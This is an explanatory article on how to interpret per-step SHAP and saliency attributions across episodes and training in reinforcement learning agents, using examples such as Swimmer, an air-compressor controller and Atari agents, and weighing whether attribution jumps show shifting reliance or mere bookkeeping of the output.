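# Interpreting Time Series of Feature Attributions in Sequential Decision Models

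## How attribution works at one step and over an episode

Feature attribution explains a machine learning model's output by giving each input, or feature, a signed share of it. If a credit model puts an applicant's risk of default well above average, an attribution divides the excess among income, existing debts and the other inputs. Researchers developed most attribution methods for models that make one prediction at a time, and later applied them to reinforcement learning, where a model makes a long run of decisions and each decision affects the situation for the next. Repeating the attribution at every decision produces a time series for each input, which is less obvious how to interpret than how to compute.

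### The agent and its task

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step it receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions; in current systems it is usually a neural network. One run from a start state to an end is an episode. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow,

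$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Since the return may depend on chance as well as on the policy, researchers mostly work with its expectation. The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$ from there on.

*Swimmer*, a standard test environment from the open-source library Gymnasium, illustrates these terms. It simulates a chain of three rigid links in a two-dimensional pool, with a motorised joint (a rotor) between each link and the next. The policy receives eight numbers: the angle of the front tip, the angles of the two rotors, the tip's velocity along the x- and y-axes, and the angular velocities of the tip and both rotors. It returns two numbers between −1 and 1, the torques on the rotors. The reward at each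 step is the tip's forward speed minus a penalty for large torques, but the penalty never exceeds 0.0002, so the reward depends almost entirely on speed. An episode always lasts 1,000 steps of 0.04 seconds each. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues trained an agent on this task that achieved an average return of 353.5, or about 14 metres of travel in 40 seconds.

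### Dividing one output among the features

Suppose that at some step the policy sets the first torque to 0.7, and that its average over many steps is 0.1. How much of the difference of 0.6 belongs to each of the eight observations? Game theorists know this as the problem of sharing a payout among players who earned it together, and Lloyd Shapley gave the standard solution in 1953. It starts from a characteristic function $v$, which gives the payoff that any subset of the players would obtain. For a policy, the players are the features and $v(C)$ is the target output (the number being explained, here the first torque) when only the features in the subset $C$ are available. With all $n$ features available, $v(F)$ is the actual output. With none, $v(\emptyset)$ is the base value. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

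$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr).$$

The difference on the right is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is the change in the output when $i$ joins the features in $C$. The fraction is the proportion of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all orders of revealing the features.

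Four axioms single out this rule:

- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the attributions sum to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each.
- Symmetry: two features that make equal marginal contributions to every subset receive equal attributions.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output, whatever subset it joins, receives zero.

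Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, restate the axioms for policies, with the probability of an action as the payoff, and prove that the Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies them. Their remark that the null-player axiom follows from the other three is wrong. A rule that splits $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$ equally among all the features satisfies the other three axioms but gives credit even to features that have no effect on the policy.

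Their example of a driverless car can be worked by hand. At a junction, the car sees a sign showing a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). Car A follows the direction, or chooses at random if it cannot see one. Car B turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and otherwise chooses at random. The probability of a right turn is as follows.

| Features available | Car A | Car B |
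|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two features can be revealed in either order. For car A, the direction adds 0.5 whether it is revealed first or second, and the distance adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. For car B, whichever feature is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each feature's Shapley value is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Both pairs sum to 0.5, the difference between certainty and the base value, as completeness requires.

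The two cars behave identically at this junction when given the whole sign. Their attributions differ only because of what each would do if given part of it. The swimmer's network, however, always takes eight numbers and has no defined output for five, so someone has to decide what a missing feature means. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

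### Estimating the values

The formula needs $v$ for every subset of the features, which means 256 subsets for the swimmer. Engelhardt and colleagues also tested SHAP on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose 27 observations give more than 134 million subsets. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of estimation methods that exists largely to avoid computing $v$ for every subset. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the family, treats the policy as a black box and uses only a sample of the subsets.

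To explain one observation, KernelSHAP first draws a number of subsets, or coalitions, and writes each as a string $z$ of zeros and ones, one digit per feature. Features marked 1 keep their current values. Features marked 0 take values from the background data, a stored set of observations; Engelhardt and colleagues drew theirs from ten episodes of the trained agent. A coalition that contains only the swimmer's three angles therefore combines the present posture with velocities from other moments. The policy runs on these composite observations, and its average output over the background data serves as the estimate of $v$ for that coalition (so the attributions depend on the background data as well as on the policy). The last step fits a linear model to the estimates,

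$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j} \phi_j z_j .$$

The intercept $\phi_0$ is the base value, and the coefficients $\phi_j$ are the attributions.

An ordinary regression would not recover Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted one does, if each coalition with $|z|$ of the $M$ features present has the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)} .$$

For the swimmer, a coalition of one feature, or of all but one, has a weight of 0.125, and a coalition of four has 0.00625, a twentieth as much. The fit therefore gives the most weight to cases where a feature acts nearly alone or joins a nearly complete set. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the linear model must exactly match the base value when no feature is present and the actual output when all are. Programmers either solve for two of the unknowns in advance or, as *shapr* (2025) describes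 for the software package of that name, replace infinity with a large constant such as a million and always include these two coalitions in the sample.

KernelSHAP imposes completeness on the fit, so the attributions add up correctly even when the sample of coalitions is small and the individual shares are rough. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual shares are accurate. The shares converge on the Shapley values for the chosen characteristic function as the sample grows, according to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), and every sampled coalition contributes to the estimates for all features at once, which makes the method efficient.

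A linear policy needs no sampling. If the torque is $b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ and the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee show that

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j]),$$

the feature's weight times its distance from its average. (They give the base value as $b$, which is correct only if every feature averages zero; in general it is $b + \sum_j w_j \mathbb{E}[x_j]$.)

### From one step to an episode

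The swimmer has two outputs, so each step requires two sets of attributions. Write $\phi_{j,k}(t)$ for the attribution of observation $j$ to torque $k$ at step $t$. Completeness then holds at every step, for each torque separately:

$$a_k(t) = \phi_{0,k} + \sum_{j=1}^{8} \phi_{j,k}(t) .$$

The base value has no $t$ because the policy and the background data stay the same throughout the episode. An episode of $T$ steps yields 8 × 2 × $T$ attributions, or 16,000 for a full-length run. An attribution trace plots one observation's attribution to one torque against time, and the swimmer has sixteen of these traces.

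Engelhardt and colleagues plot all sixteen attributions over about 70 steps, roughly two oscillations of the body. The tip's velocity along the y-axis has a large attribution for the first torque and almost none for the second. The angle of the second rotor has a large attribution for the second torque and a much smaller one for the first. Some attributions also swing from strongly positive to strongly negative within a few steps, and Engelhardt and colleagues warn against reading these swings as changes in importance.

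Each point on a trace explains one action in one state and is computed separately from the points on either side. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. The method behind an attribution trace explains single actions, even though the trace looks like an explanation of a sequence.

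Many analysts reduce the 16,000 numbers before looking at them, and each reduction loses information. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, sum the attributions over the action dimensions to get one trace per feature for their controller of factory air compressors. This is valid because, by linearity, the result is the attribution for the sum of the outputs. But on the swimmer, a feature that raised one torque by 0.4 and lowered the other by 0.4 would have a summed attribution of zero. Averaging the absolute attributions over all steps gives a single ranking of the features but discards the order of events. The averages can also be close to zero when the output hardly varies, because there is then little to divide among the features. This happened in *ReShap* (2026), a project that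 builds interpretable policies from SHAP values, with an agent for the video game Ms. Pac-Man that took the same action throughout its run.

### A fixed policy and a learning one

Attributions can also form a time series over training, and the curve may look just like a trace from an episode. *SafeRL-Lite* (Mishra, Vi and colleagues, 2025) plots SHAP values for an agent learning to balance a pole on a cart. The values fluctuate at first, and then the pole's angle comes to dominate. The horizontal axis counts training episodes, so each point belongs to a different version of the policy.

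Bezold and colleagues' compressor study shows attributions changing with the inputs and with the network. They varied the demand for air over time, held the pressure constant and computed attributions at every step for the trained controller. The attribution of the demand forecast rose with demand and turned negative when demand was low, although the network stayed the same. They also examined an earlier version of the network, saved after only five training iterations. In that version, the load level of one compressor ranked first, ahead of the pressure, which ranks first in the trained controller.

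Isolating the effect of learning requires holding the inputs fixed. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) did this with saliency maps, a related technique that highlights influential parts of an image, by feeding frames from fully trained agents' games to copies of the agents saved every ten million training frames. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a procedure in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They evaluate every saved copy on the same small set of inputs, so any variation in the result must come from the network's weights. In an attribution trace within an episode, by contrast, the weights stay constant and the inputs change.

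A changing policy also makes attributions harder to compute. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sampling-based estimates, as in KernelSHAP, must be recomputed from scratch whenever the policy changes. They instead trained a second network to predict Shapley values while the agent was still learning a small code-breaking game. When the second network received one or two updates per policy update, its errors spiked as the agent improved quickly. With ten or fifty updates, the errors stayed fairly low.

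None of this arises within an episode, because the function from observations to torques is fixed. If the policy has no memory, the same observation receives the same attributions at step 10 and at step 900, apart from sampling noise. But even a fixed network's torques may change sharply with the tip's velocity in one posture and hardly at all in another, and in that sense its use of the feature can change from step to step.

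Two toy policies show that the same change in an attribution can have different causes. In the first, the torque is $0.5\,x_1$ and $x_1$ averages zero. When $x_1$ falls from 0.4 to −0.4, its attribution falls from 0.2 to −0.2, although the policy responds to $x_1$ exactly as before. In the second, the torque is the product $x_1 x_2$ of two independent features that both average zero. Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected torque at zero, so the feature added second receives the whole product, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature half. If $x_1$ stays at 0.8 while $x_2$ falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the attribution of $x_1$ again falls from 0.2 to −0.2, but now because the policy's response to $x_1$ has reversed, so that a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the torque instead of raising it.

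The trace of $x_1$ is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a jump in a trace alone whether the policy's use of the feature has changed or only the policy's input and output have.

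## The view that attributions show what the agent relies on at each moment

Many researchers read an attribution trace as a record of what the agent relies on and when. On this view, if a feature's attribution is large at step 40 and near zero at step 60, the policy used the feature at step 40 and hardly used it at step 60. The main argument for the view is that a controller faces different situations within one episode, so an average over the episode can hide what matters in each.

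Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, studied a video-streaming agent that chooses the picture quality of each chunk of a video. Its reward rises with quality and falls when playback stalls or the quality changes. They gave each input an influence score at every decision and plotted three inputs' scores over the episode. For most of the first 80%, the quality of the previous chunk scored highest, at about 0.3. In the last 20%, the score for the number of chunks remaining tripled to about 0.45 and overtook it. Jabbari and colleagues explain that the agent can choose higher quality near the end because there is less risk of a stall when little video is left to play. Averaged over the whole episode, the scores would be roughly 0.21 for the chunks remaining and at least 0.24 for the previous quality, so a ranking based on averages would not show the change.

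The influence score comes from a log of past decisions rather than from the policy network, and it is not a SHAP value. An input scores highly when its current category (few chunks left, for example) has coincided with a distinctive mix of actions and the agent has just taken an action typical of that category. The score for chunks left could therefore rise near the end of the video even if the agent were responding to a full buffer, as long as the buffer tends to be full by then.

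In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) found much faster changes in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 observations and six torques. They recorded 5,000 steps of a trained policy and grouped similar states, choosing ten groups because that number made the next group easiest to predict from the current one. The groups match phases of the gait, such as landing on the front leg, leaning back and taking off, and most visits to a phase lasted a single step. After take-off, the robot usually either began a new stride (276 times) or went through a longer sequence with an extra landing (244 times).

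For each phase they fitted an Explainable Boosting Machine, a model that approximates each torque by a sum of separate curves, one per feature:

$$a = b + \sum_i f_i(s_i).$$

The fit explained between 61% and 90% of the variance and was best for take-off. In separate models for the two outcomes of take-off, the body's pitch rate contributed notably more before the longer sequence. Those steps are only 5% of the data, and Yasui and colleagues argue that averaging over the episode would have diluted the finding.

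They overstate the contrast when they call pitch rate unimportant in the other phases, because their results place it among the strongest influences in two of them. A larger contribution also doesn't necessarily mean a stronger response. If $f_i$ is a straight line with slope $w$, its average size is $|w|$ times the feature's average distance from its mean. Pitch rate could therefore contribute more before the longer sequence only because it varies more then.

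### Saliency videos and coloured traces

Researchers were reading attributions moment by moment before they applied SHAP to control. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Sam Greydanus and three colleagues at Oregon State University made saliency videos of game-playing agents. They blurred a small patch of the current frame around pixel $(i,j)$ and measured how far the policy's output moved:

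$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the blur in its last frame, and $\pi_u$ stands for the scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Unlike SHAP values, these attributions have no sign and do not add up to the output.

The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied beat the built-in opponent in more than 95% of games, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. It seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. In the saliency video, however, blurring the agent's own paddle changed the policy as the ball approached, while blurring the ball hardly did. After the shot, only blurring the ball affected the policy. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves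 that works against this predictable opponent. But the agent has a memory, and the blur affects only the current frame, so blurring the ball might also have little effect on an agent that tracked it from frame to frame.

In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. The far left of the wall became salient for the agent's estimate of its return and stayed salient for about 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues interpret this literally as a change in what the agent relies on, describing it as entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

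They also checked their method against a known answer. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained one set of agents with these hints and another with random pixels in the same place. Nobody could tell the two sets apart from their play, but the saliency videos showed which agents depended on the hints. Among 31 students who watched an agent of each kind play Breakout, the share who thought the hint-dependent agent had the more robust strategy fell from 48% to 26% once they saw the saliency. The hints were present in every frame, so the check shows that saliency can detect a lasting dependence. It does not show that saliency can date the beginning or end of one, as the tunnelling claim requires. (*Exploratory Not Explanatory* made such claims a subject of study in their own right: *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collected 46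 of them from 11 papers, including the one about the Pong paddle.)

SHAP gave this kind of display signed attributions that sum to a fixed total. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) trained an agent to drive a simulated car along a single-lane road with changing speed limits. The agent receives seven features: its speed, its previous acceleration, the current limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. It outputs one number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). Their "RL-SHAP diagram" plots each feature along the route and colours the curve by its SHAP value, red where the feature raises the action and blue where it lowers it.

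At 270 metres, for example, the car was travelling at 21.7 metres per second and the limit had just risen to 33.3. The base value was 0.08. The current limit added 1.45, the car's speed subtracted 0.78 and its previous acceleration added 0.09. The action was 1.0, so the other four features together added about 0.16. Liessner and colleagues conclude that the agent was accelerating fully mainly because of the high limit. They read the rest of the route the same way. The car's low speed pushed the action up over the first 70 metres, and the distance to the next limit pulled it down around 300 metres, where a lower limit lay ahead.

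This reading fits common sense, and the diagram would make some errors obvious, such as a high speed that increased acceleration. But a grey curve is easy to misread. Liessner and colleagues judge the features that describe the limit after next to be less important to the agent because their curves stayed mostly grey. On this route, no second limit ever came within range, so the distance to it stayed at its maximum of 150 metres. They also drew their background data from the same drive, so replacing the distance with a background value left it unchanged. Its attribution therefore had to be zero, even though the policy could respond strongly to a second limit elsewhere. The diagram also depends on having a single action to explain, and Engelhardt and colleagues note that it is harder to use for robots with several.

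### Rising attributions during training

Mishra and colleagues applied the reliance reading to learning. In their SafeRL-Lite experiment, the pole's angle increasingly dominated the attributions as training progressed, and they took this to mean that interpretable behaviour matching the physics of the task was emerging. Because these attributions were tracked over training, they can at most show that successive versions of the policy came to rely more on the angle, not that a finished policy shifts its reliance while it balances the pole.

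Even the claim about learning is uncertain, because training changes several things at once. The target output here is a Q-value, the return the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent collects more reward the longer it keeps the pole up, so Q-values tend to grow during training, and their attributions may grow with them. But a better agent also keeps the pole closer to upright, which narrows the range of angles and tends to shrink the attributions. In addition, a feature that raises the Q-values of pushing left and pushing right by the same amount could have large attributions without affecting which one the agent chooses.

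The change of scale can be large. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) compares SHAP values for a cybersecurity agent after 10 and after 25 training episodes. The range of the scores behind its action probabilities widened from about [−0.75, 0.5] to about [−7, 7.5], more than a factor of eleven. The paper explains the small, scattered attributions at episode 10 as the result of weak and competing signals, but they would probably have been small anyway, because there was so little variation in the output to divide up.

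It is also unclear which feature the SafeRL-Lite curve shows. Mishra and colleagues label feature 0 as the pole's angle and feature 1 as its angular velocity. The environment's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, lists features 0 and 1 as the cart's position and velocity, and feature 2 as the pole's angle. Mishra and colleagues mention no reordering. If the standard order applies, the rising curve shows the cart's position, which has the lowest mean SHAP value in their table (0.065, against 0.416 for the pole's angle). They cite the curve's agreement with physical intuition as support for SHAP, but they would have found the same agreement if the curve were mislabelled.

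### Moving one input at a time

Bezold and colleagues avoided some of these problems by keeping the policy fixed and choosing its inputs themselves. Their controller runs three 30-kilowatt compressors, one fixed-speed and two variable-speed, that supply a tool factory through about five cubic metres of storage. It receives the air pressure, a forecast of demand for the next few five-second steps and the current load of each compressor, and returns a setpoint for each one. They trained it in a simulation based on two weeks of factory data, with penalties for energy costs, excess pressure and frequent switching. On a representative day from the data, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller.

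Bezold and colleagues obtained attribution traces from two sweeps. The first was the demand sweep described earlier, in which the forecast's attribution followed demand. In the second, they moved the pressure in waves and held demand constant. All other inputs stayed fixed in both sweeps. They plotted the SHAP values for the summed setpoints under the signal they had applied. In the pressure sweep, the attribution of pressure was always positive and grew mainly while the pressure was rising or falling, and the compressor loads had small, steady attributions. They concluded that the controller adapts logically to changing inputs and follows physically plausible principles.

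They call these closed-loop trajectories, but the sweeps in fact break the loop. In the factory, the compressors' output alters the pressure, which is one of the next inputs. In a sweep the pressure follows its planned course whatever the controller does, and this is an advantage for interpretation. Suppose that feature 1 does not interact with the others, so that the output is $g(x_1) + h(x_2, \dots, x_n)$. If only $x_1$ moves, from $a$ to $b$, then

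$$\phi_1(b) - \phi_1(a) = g(b) - g(a),$$

which is the whole change in the output, and every other attribution stays constant. The trace of $x_1$ is then simply the policy's response to $x_1$, shifted up or down by a constant.

Sweeping one input while holding the others constant also reveals interactions. If we hold $x_2$ at 0.5 in the policy $x_1 x_2$ from the previous section and sweep $x_1$ from −0.8 to 0.8, the torque rises from −0.4 to 0.4, and both attributions rise from −0.2 to 0.2. The attribution of $x_2$ changes although $x_2$ does not, which can only happen if the two features interact. In an ordinary episode $x_2$ would also be changing, so a change in its attribution would not by itself reveal an interaction. The small attributions of the constant inputs in the compressor sweeps therefore suggest that interactions were weak under those conditions.

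A single sweep cannot show reliance shifting between situations, so the analyst has to repeat it with the other inputs held at different values. With $x_2$ at −0.5, the sweep of $x_1$ gives a falling trace instead of a rising one, whereas for the policy $0.5\,x_1$ the trace rises with the same slope every time. Repeated sweeps therefore distinguish the two toy policies, which a single trace from an ordinary episode could not do.

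Bezold and colleagues ran repeated sweeps of this kind, but recorded the setpoints directly instead of computing SHAP values. They varied the forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, at each of five pressures between 7.9 and 8.3 bar. At the lower pressures, the controller's output rose with forecast demand, smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three. They interpret the jumps as thresholds for bringing in another machine. The SHAP values show the same direction of effect. This supports the calculation, but it is not independent evidence of how the controller behaves in the factory, because both tests used artificial inputs to the same network.

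Gradients and SHAP mostly ranked the features in the same order. Averaged over 800 random states, the gradient of the output was largest for pressure and second largest for the first forecast value. In the version with three compressors and a three-step forecast, however, SHAP ranked the load of one compressor above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked the forecast above all the loads. Both rankings can be correct. In a linear policy, the gradient is just the weight, while the average size of the SHAP value also depends on how widely the feature varies. A feature with a weight of 0.5 and an average deviation of 0.1 has an average SHAP size of 0.05, which is less than the 0.06 of a feature with a weight of 0.2 and an average deviation of 0.3. Jumps in the response could also make the rankings differ, because the gradient is small everywhere except at the jump. "What the agent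 relies on" can therefore mean the input to which it is most sensitive or the input that accounts for most of the variation in its actions, and these may differ.

Sweeps can create situations that would never occur. Pressure would not hold steady, for example, if a lone compressor faced three times the demand it could meet, and a swimmer's joint cannot turn while its angular velocity stays at zero. Liessner and colleagues explained states from actual drives because random inputs might form combinations on which the agent had never trained. Ordinary episodes avoid this problem, but many inputs change together in them, so the cause of a change is harder to identify than in a sweep.

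The pressure sweep seems hard to reconcile with another of Bezold and colleagues' plots. For randomly sampled states, they found that SHAP values fell almost linearly with pressure, from strongly positive at low pressure to strongly negative at high pressure. On that pattern, the attribution in the sweep should peak when the pressure is lowest, not while it is rising or falling, and should turn negative if the wave goes far enough above the average. The attribution might have stayed positive only because the wave stayed on the low side. The timing is harder to explain, unless the controller responds to the direction of change as well as to the level. That is possible because its network includes a memory, although Bezold and colleagues describe the policy as depending only on the current state. The setpoints, which are the output the attributions are supposed to add up to, would help settle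 the question, but the figure shows only the attributions and the input signal.

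## The view that attributions only divide up the agent's output

Other researchers hold that attributions only divide up the gap between the policy's output and its base value at each step. When the output jumps, so does the gap, and the attributions must change even if the policy uses every feature as before. On this view, a steep rise or fall in an attribution trace is not evidence that the agent has begun to rely on different features.

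Engelhardt and colleagues argued for this view at a conference on explainable AI in Valletta in July 2024, using the swimmer as their example. They plotted the torque on the first rotor above the traces of its eight attributions. The attribution of the tip's sideways velocity (along the y-axis) drops from strongly positive to strongly negative around step 10 and climbs back around step 25. Because the torque itself jumps and the attributions have to add up to it, Engelhardt and colleagues say it is wrong to conclude that the agent gave the velocity a new role at step 10 and restored the old one at step 25.

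The rhythm of the swimming supports this view. With two oscillations in about 70 steps, a trace that falls and rises once per oscillation would reverse about 57 times in a run of 1,000 steps. The agent might change how it uses the velocity 57 times in 40 seconds, but a fixed rule that sets the torque in proportion to the velocity would explain the pattern more simply. Engelhardt and colleagues also measure a feature's importance by its average absolute attribution, so a swing from 0.8 to −0.8 does not change its importance.

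They instead recommend the reading that, whatever the torque is, the sideways velocity makes a large contribution of the same sign. This describes the plot correctly but does not show how the policy responds to the velocity.

The older reading is still in use despite the warning. Saulières describes a chart of SHAP values along an episode as showing how each feature's importance varies over time. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) supports the warning for models that face changing data, arguing that repeating a static explanation at different moments does little to explain how and why a system's behaviour changes.

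### The changes add up, but not one by one

The bookkeeping argument follows from completeness, which holds at every step with the same base value. Subtracting the equation for step $t$ from the one for a later step $t'$ removes the base value and leaves

$$a(t') - a(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(\phi_j(t') - \phi_j(t)\bigr).$$

The changes in all the attributions between two steps sum to the change in the output, provided both steps use the same target output and the same base value. This holds even for rough estimates from KernelSHAP.

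Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, proved a version of this identity for models that read a sliding window of past observations, provided that the attribution method is linear and complete and keeps a fixed baseline. Their version separates the observations that have entered the window from those that have left it and those that stayed but whose influence changed. A policy without memory reads one observation at a time, so between neighbouring steps nothing stays in the window and the formula reduces to the one above. (Kim and colleagues also built methods that attribute the change itself.)

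The meaning of a difference between two sets of attributions depends on what changed between them. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) subtract the attributions of two versions of a model for the same input. The attributions changed a great deal when they gave a classifier a different kind of decision function, but the ten top-ranked features stayed the same when they made a cosmetic change to its settings. Those differences come from changing the model, whereas only the input changes during an episode.

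The identity constrains only the sum of the attributions, so it does not imply Engelhardt and colleagues' claim that if the output jumps, a feature with a high contribution "needs to have a similar jump". If the torque falls by 1.6, at least one of the swimmer's eight attributions must fall by 0.2 or more, but the identity does not determine which.

A policy with two inputs provides a counterexample. Let the torque be $x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs average zero. Suppose $x_1$ stays at 0.8 while $x_2$ falls from 0.1 to −0.7, so the torque drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The attribution of $x_1$ does not change, but it is larger in size than that of $x_2$ both before the drop (0.8 against 0.1) and after it (0.8 against −0.7).

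The claim holds when one feature accounts for nearly the whole output. If the other attributions together never exceed 0.05 in size, the main feature's attribution must match the output's jump to within 0.1. The swimmer's sideways velocity may nearly meet this condition for the first rotor, but a high contribution does not guarantee it.

The identity also creates a problem for measures that reward smooth traces. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a score for how consistently explanations evolve over time. It equals $1/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the average distance between the attributions at neighbouring steps, so a score of 1 means that the attributions never change. They intend it to measure the smoothness of explanations independently of the smoothness of predictions, but for a complete method the two are linked. If the base value is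 fixed and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the attributions, the distance cannot be smaller than the change in the output. For a controller that alternates between −1 and 1 at every step, $D$ is therefore at least 2, and no complete method can score above 1/3, however accurate it is.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation, which ignores the model entirely, gets a perfect score. In one comparison, constant attributions scored 1.0 and a gradient-based method scored 0.21. Yet a linear model trained on the features that the gradient-based method ranked highest explained 87% of the variance, while one trained on the constant method's choice explained none. In their tests on brain recordings, body movements and electricity demand, even random attributions changed less from step to step than SHAP values did. Smoothness is therefore a poor test of whether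 a trace is right. *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (2023) had already proposed a more suitable measure, which combines the changes in the attributions, the prediction and the input with whether the predicted class has flipped. It was designed for deliberate alterations of one time series, but the same comparison makes sense between two steps of an episode.

### Four jumps with different causes

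The table shows four ways attributions can jump. The inputs are independent and average zero, except for $g$, which averages 0.5. Local sensitivity is the change in the output per small change in one feature, with the others held at their current values.

| Policy and event | Target output | Attributions | Local sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $a = 0.8v + 0.2\theta$, with $\theta = 0.5$ and $v$ going from 1 to −1 | 0.9 → −0.7 | $v$: 0.8 → −0.8; $\theta$: 0.1 → 0.1 | to $v$: 0.8 → 0.8 |
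| Sum: $a = x_1 + x_2$, with the inputs going from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 1 → 1 | $x_1$: 1 → 0; $x_2$: 0 → 1 | to each: 1 → 1 |
| Gate: $a = v g$, with $v = 1$ and $g$ going from 1 to 0 | 1 → 0 | $v$: 0.75 → 0.25; $g$: 0.25 → −0.25 | to $v$: 1 → 0 |
| Switch: probability of the chosen action, with action 1 going from 0.51 to 0.49 | 0.51 → 0.51 | total: 0.21 → −0.19 | reverses sign |

The linear policy behaves the way Engelhardt and colleagues suppose the swimmer behaves. Its weight on $v$ stays at 0.8, so the attribution changes sign only because $v$ does. The output falls by 1.6, and the change in the attribution of $v$ accounts for all of it.

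With the sum, both attributions jump although the output stays at 1, so a jump in the output cannot explain every jump in a trace. But the policy still uses each input as it did before. The attributions jump because one input went down while the other went up.

Something similar can happen in a real model. *Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024), an MIT master's thesis on predicting brake-pad failures in wind turbines, compares the predictions for one turbine on two dates in January 2020. The estimated probability of failure fell only from 17.3% to 11.8%, but the three feature contributions that changed most all changed sign.

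Changes in individual attributions can also be the most informative part of the plot when their total stays steady, because they can reveal a problem that the total hides. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a model predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and the attributions divided up the size of its error. Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The overall error did not clearly show the swap, but the attribution for one of the rooms shifted from negative, meaning that the room label reduced the error, to positive, meaning that it increased the error. The model had stayed the same, but the meaning of one of its inputs had changed. Error is hard to use as the target in reinforcement learning because an agent's controller rarely comes with a correct answer for each step.

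Closing the gate really changes how the output depends on $v$. With no feature known, the expected output is 0. Knowing that $v = 1$ raises it to 0.5, because the gate is half open on average, while knowing $g$ alone leaves it at 0. When the gate is open, $v$ therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after $g$, which gives an attribution of 0.75. When the gate is closed, $v$ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after $g$, which gives 0.25. The attribution falls while $v$ stays at 1 because a closed gate blocks $v$ completely. The trace understates this change, since $v$ keeps an attribution of 0.25 when no change in $v$ could affect the output.

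The output jumps here too, so anyone who dismissed every jump in a trace that coincides with a jump in the output would miss a change in what the policy responds to. The bookkeeping argument therefore shows that a jump in a trace need not mean a change in use, but it does not rule one out.

Switching the explained output whenever the agent's preferred action changes is an error in the analysis. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the base values are 0.30 for the probability of action 1 and 0.70 for the probability of action 2. At the first step, the agent prefers action 1 with a probability of 0.51, and the attributions sum to 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21. At the next step, the probability of action 1 is 0.49, so the agent prefers action 2. If the analyst always explains the preferred action, the attributions now explain action 2's probability of 0.51 and sum to 0.51 − 0.70 = −0.19. The total has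 dropped by 0.40 because the base value changed, although the policy has barely changed.

The individual traces are distorted as well. With two actions, anything that raises one action's probability lowers the other's by the same amount. A feature that contributes 0.15 to action 1 at both steps would therefore appear to go from 0.15 to −0.15 when the explanation switches to action 2. If the analyst had explained action 1 throughout, the total would have gone from 0.21 to 0.19 and the feature's trace would have been flat.

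### One output, plotted with its traces

Engelhardt and colleagues routinely plot the target output above the traces, which helps to distinguish these cases. If the base value is fixed and the output is flat, changes in the traces must cancel out, as they do for the sum. If the output is flat but the changes do not cancel out, the base value has changed, usually because the target has switched. The plot cannot be used to distinguish the linear policy from the gate, because in both cases the output and an attribution fall together.

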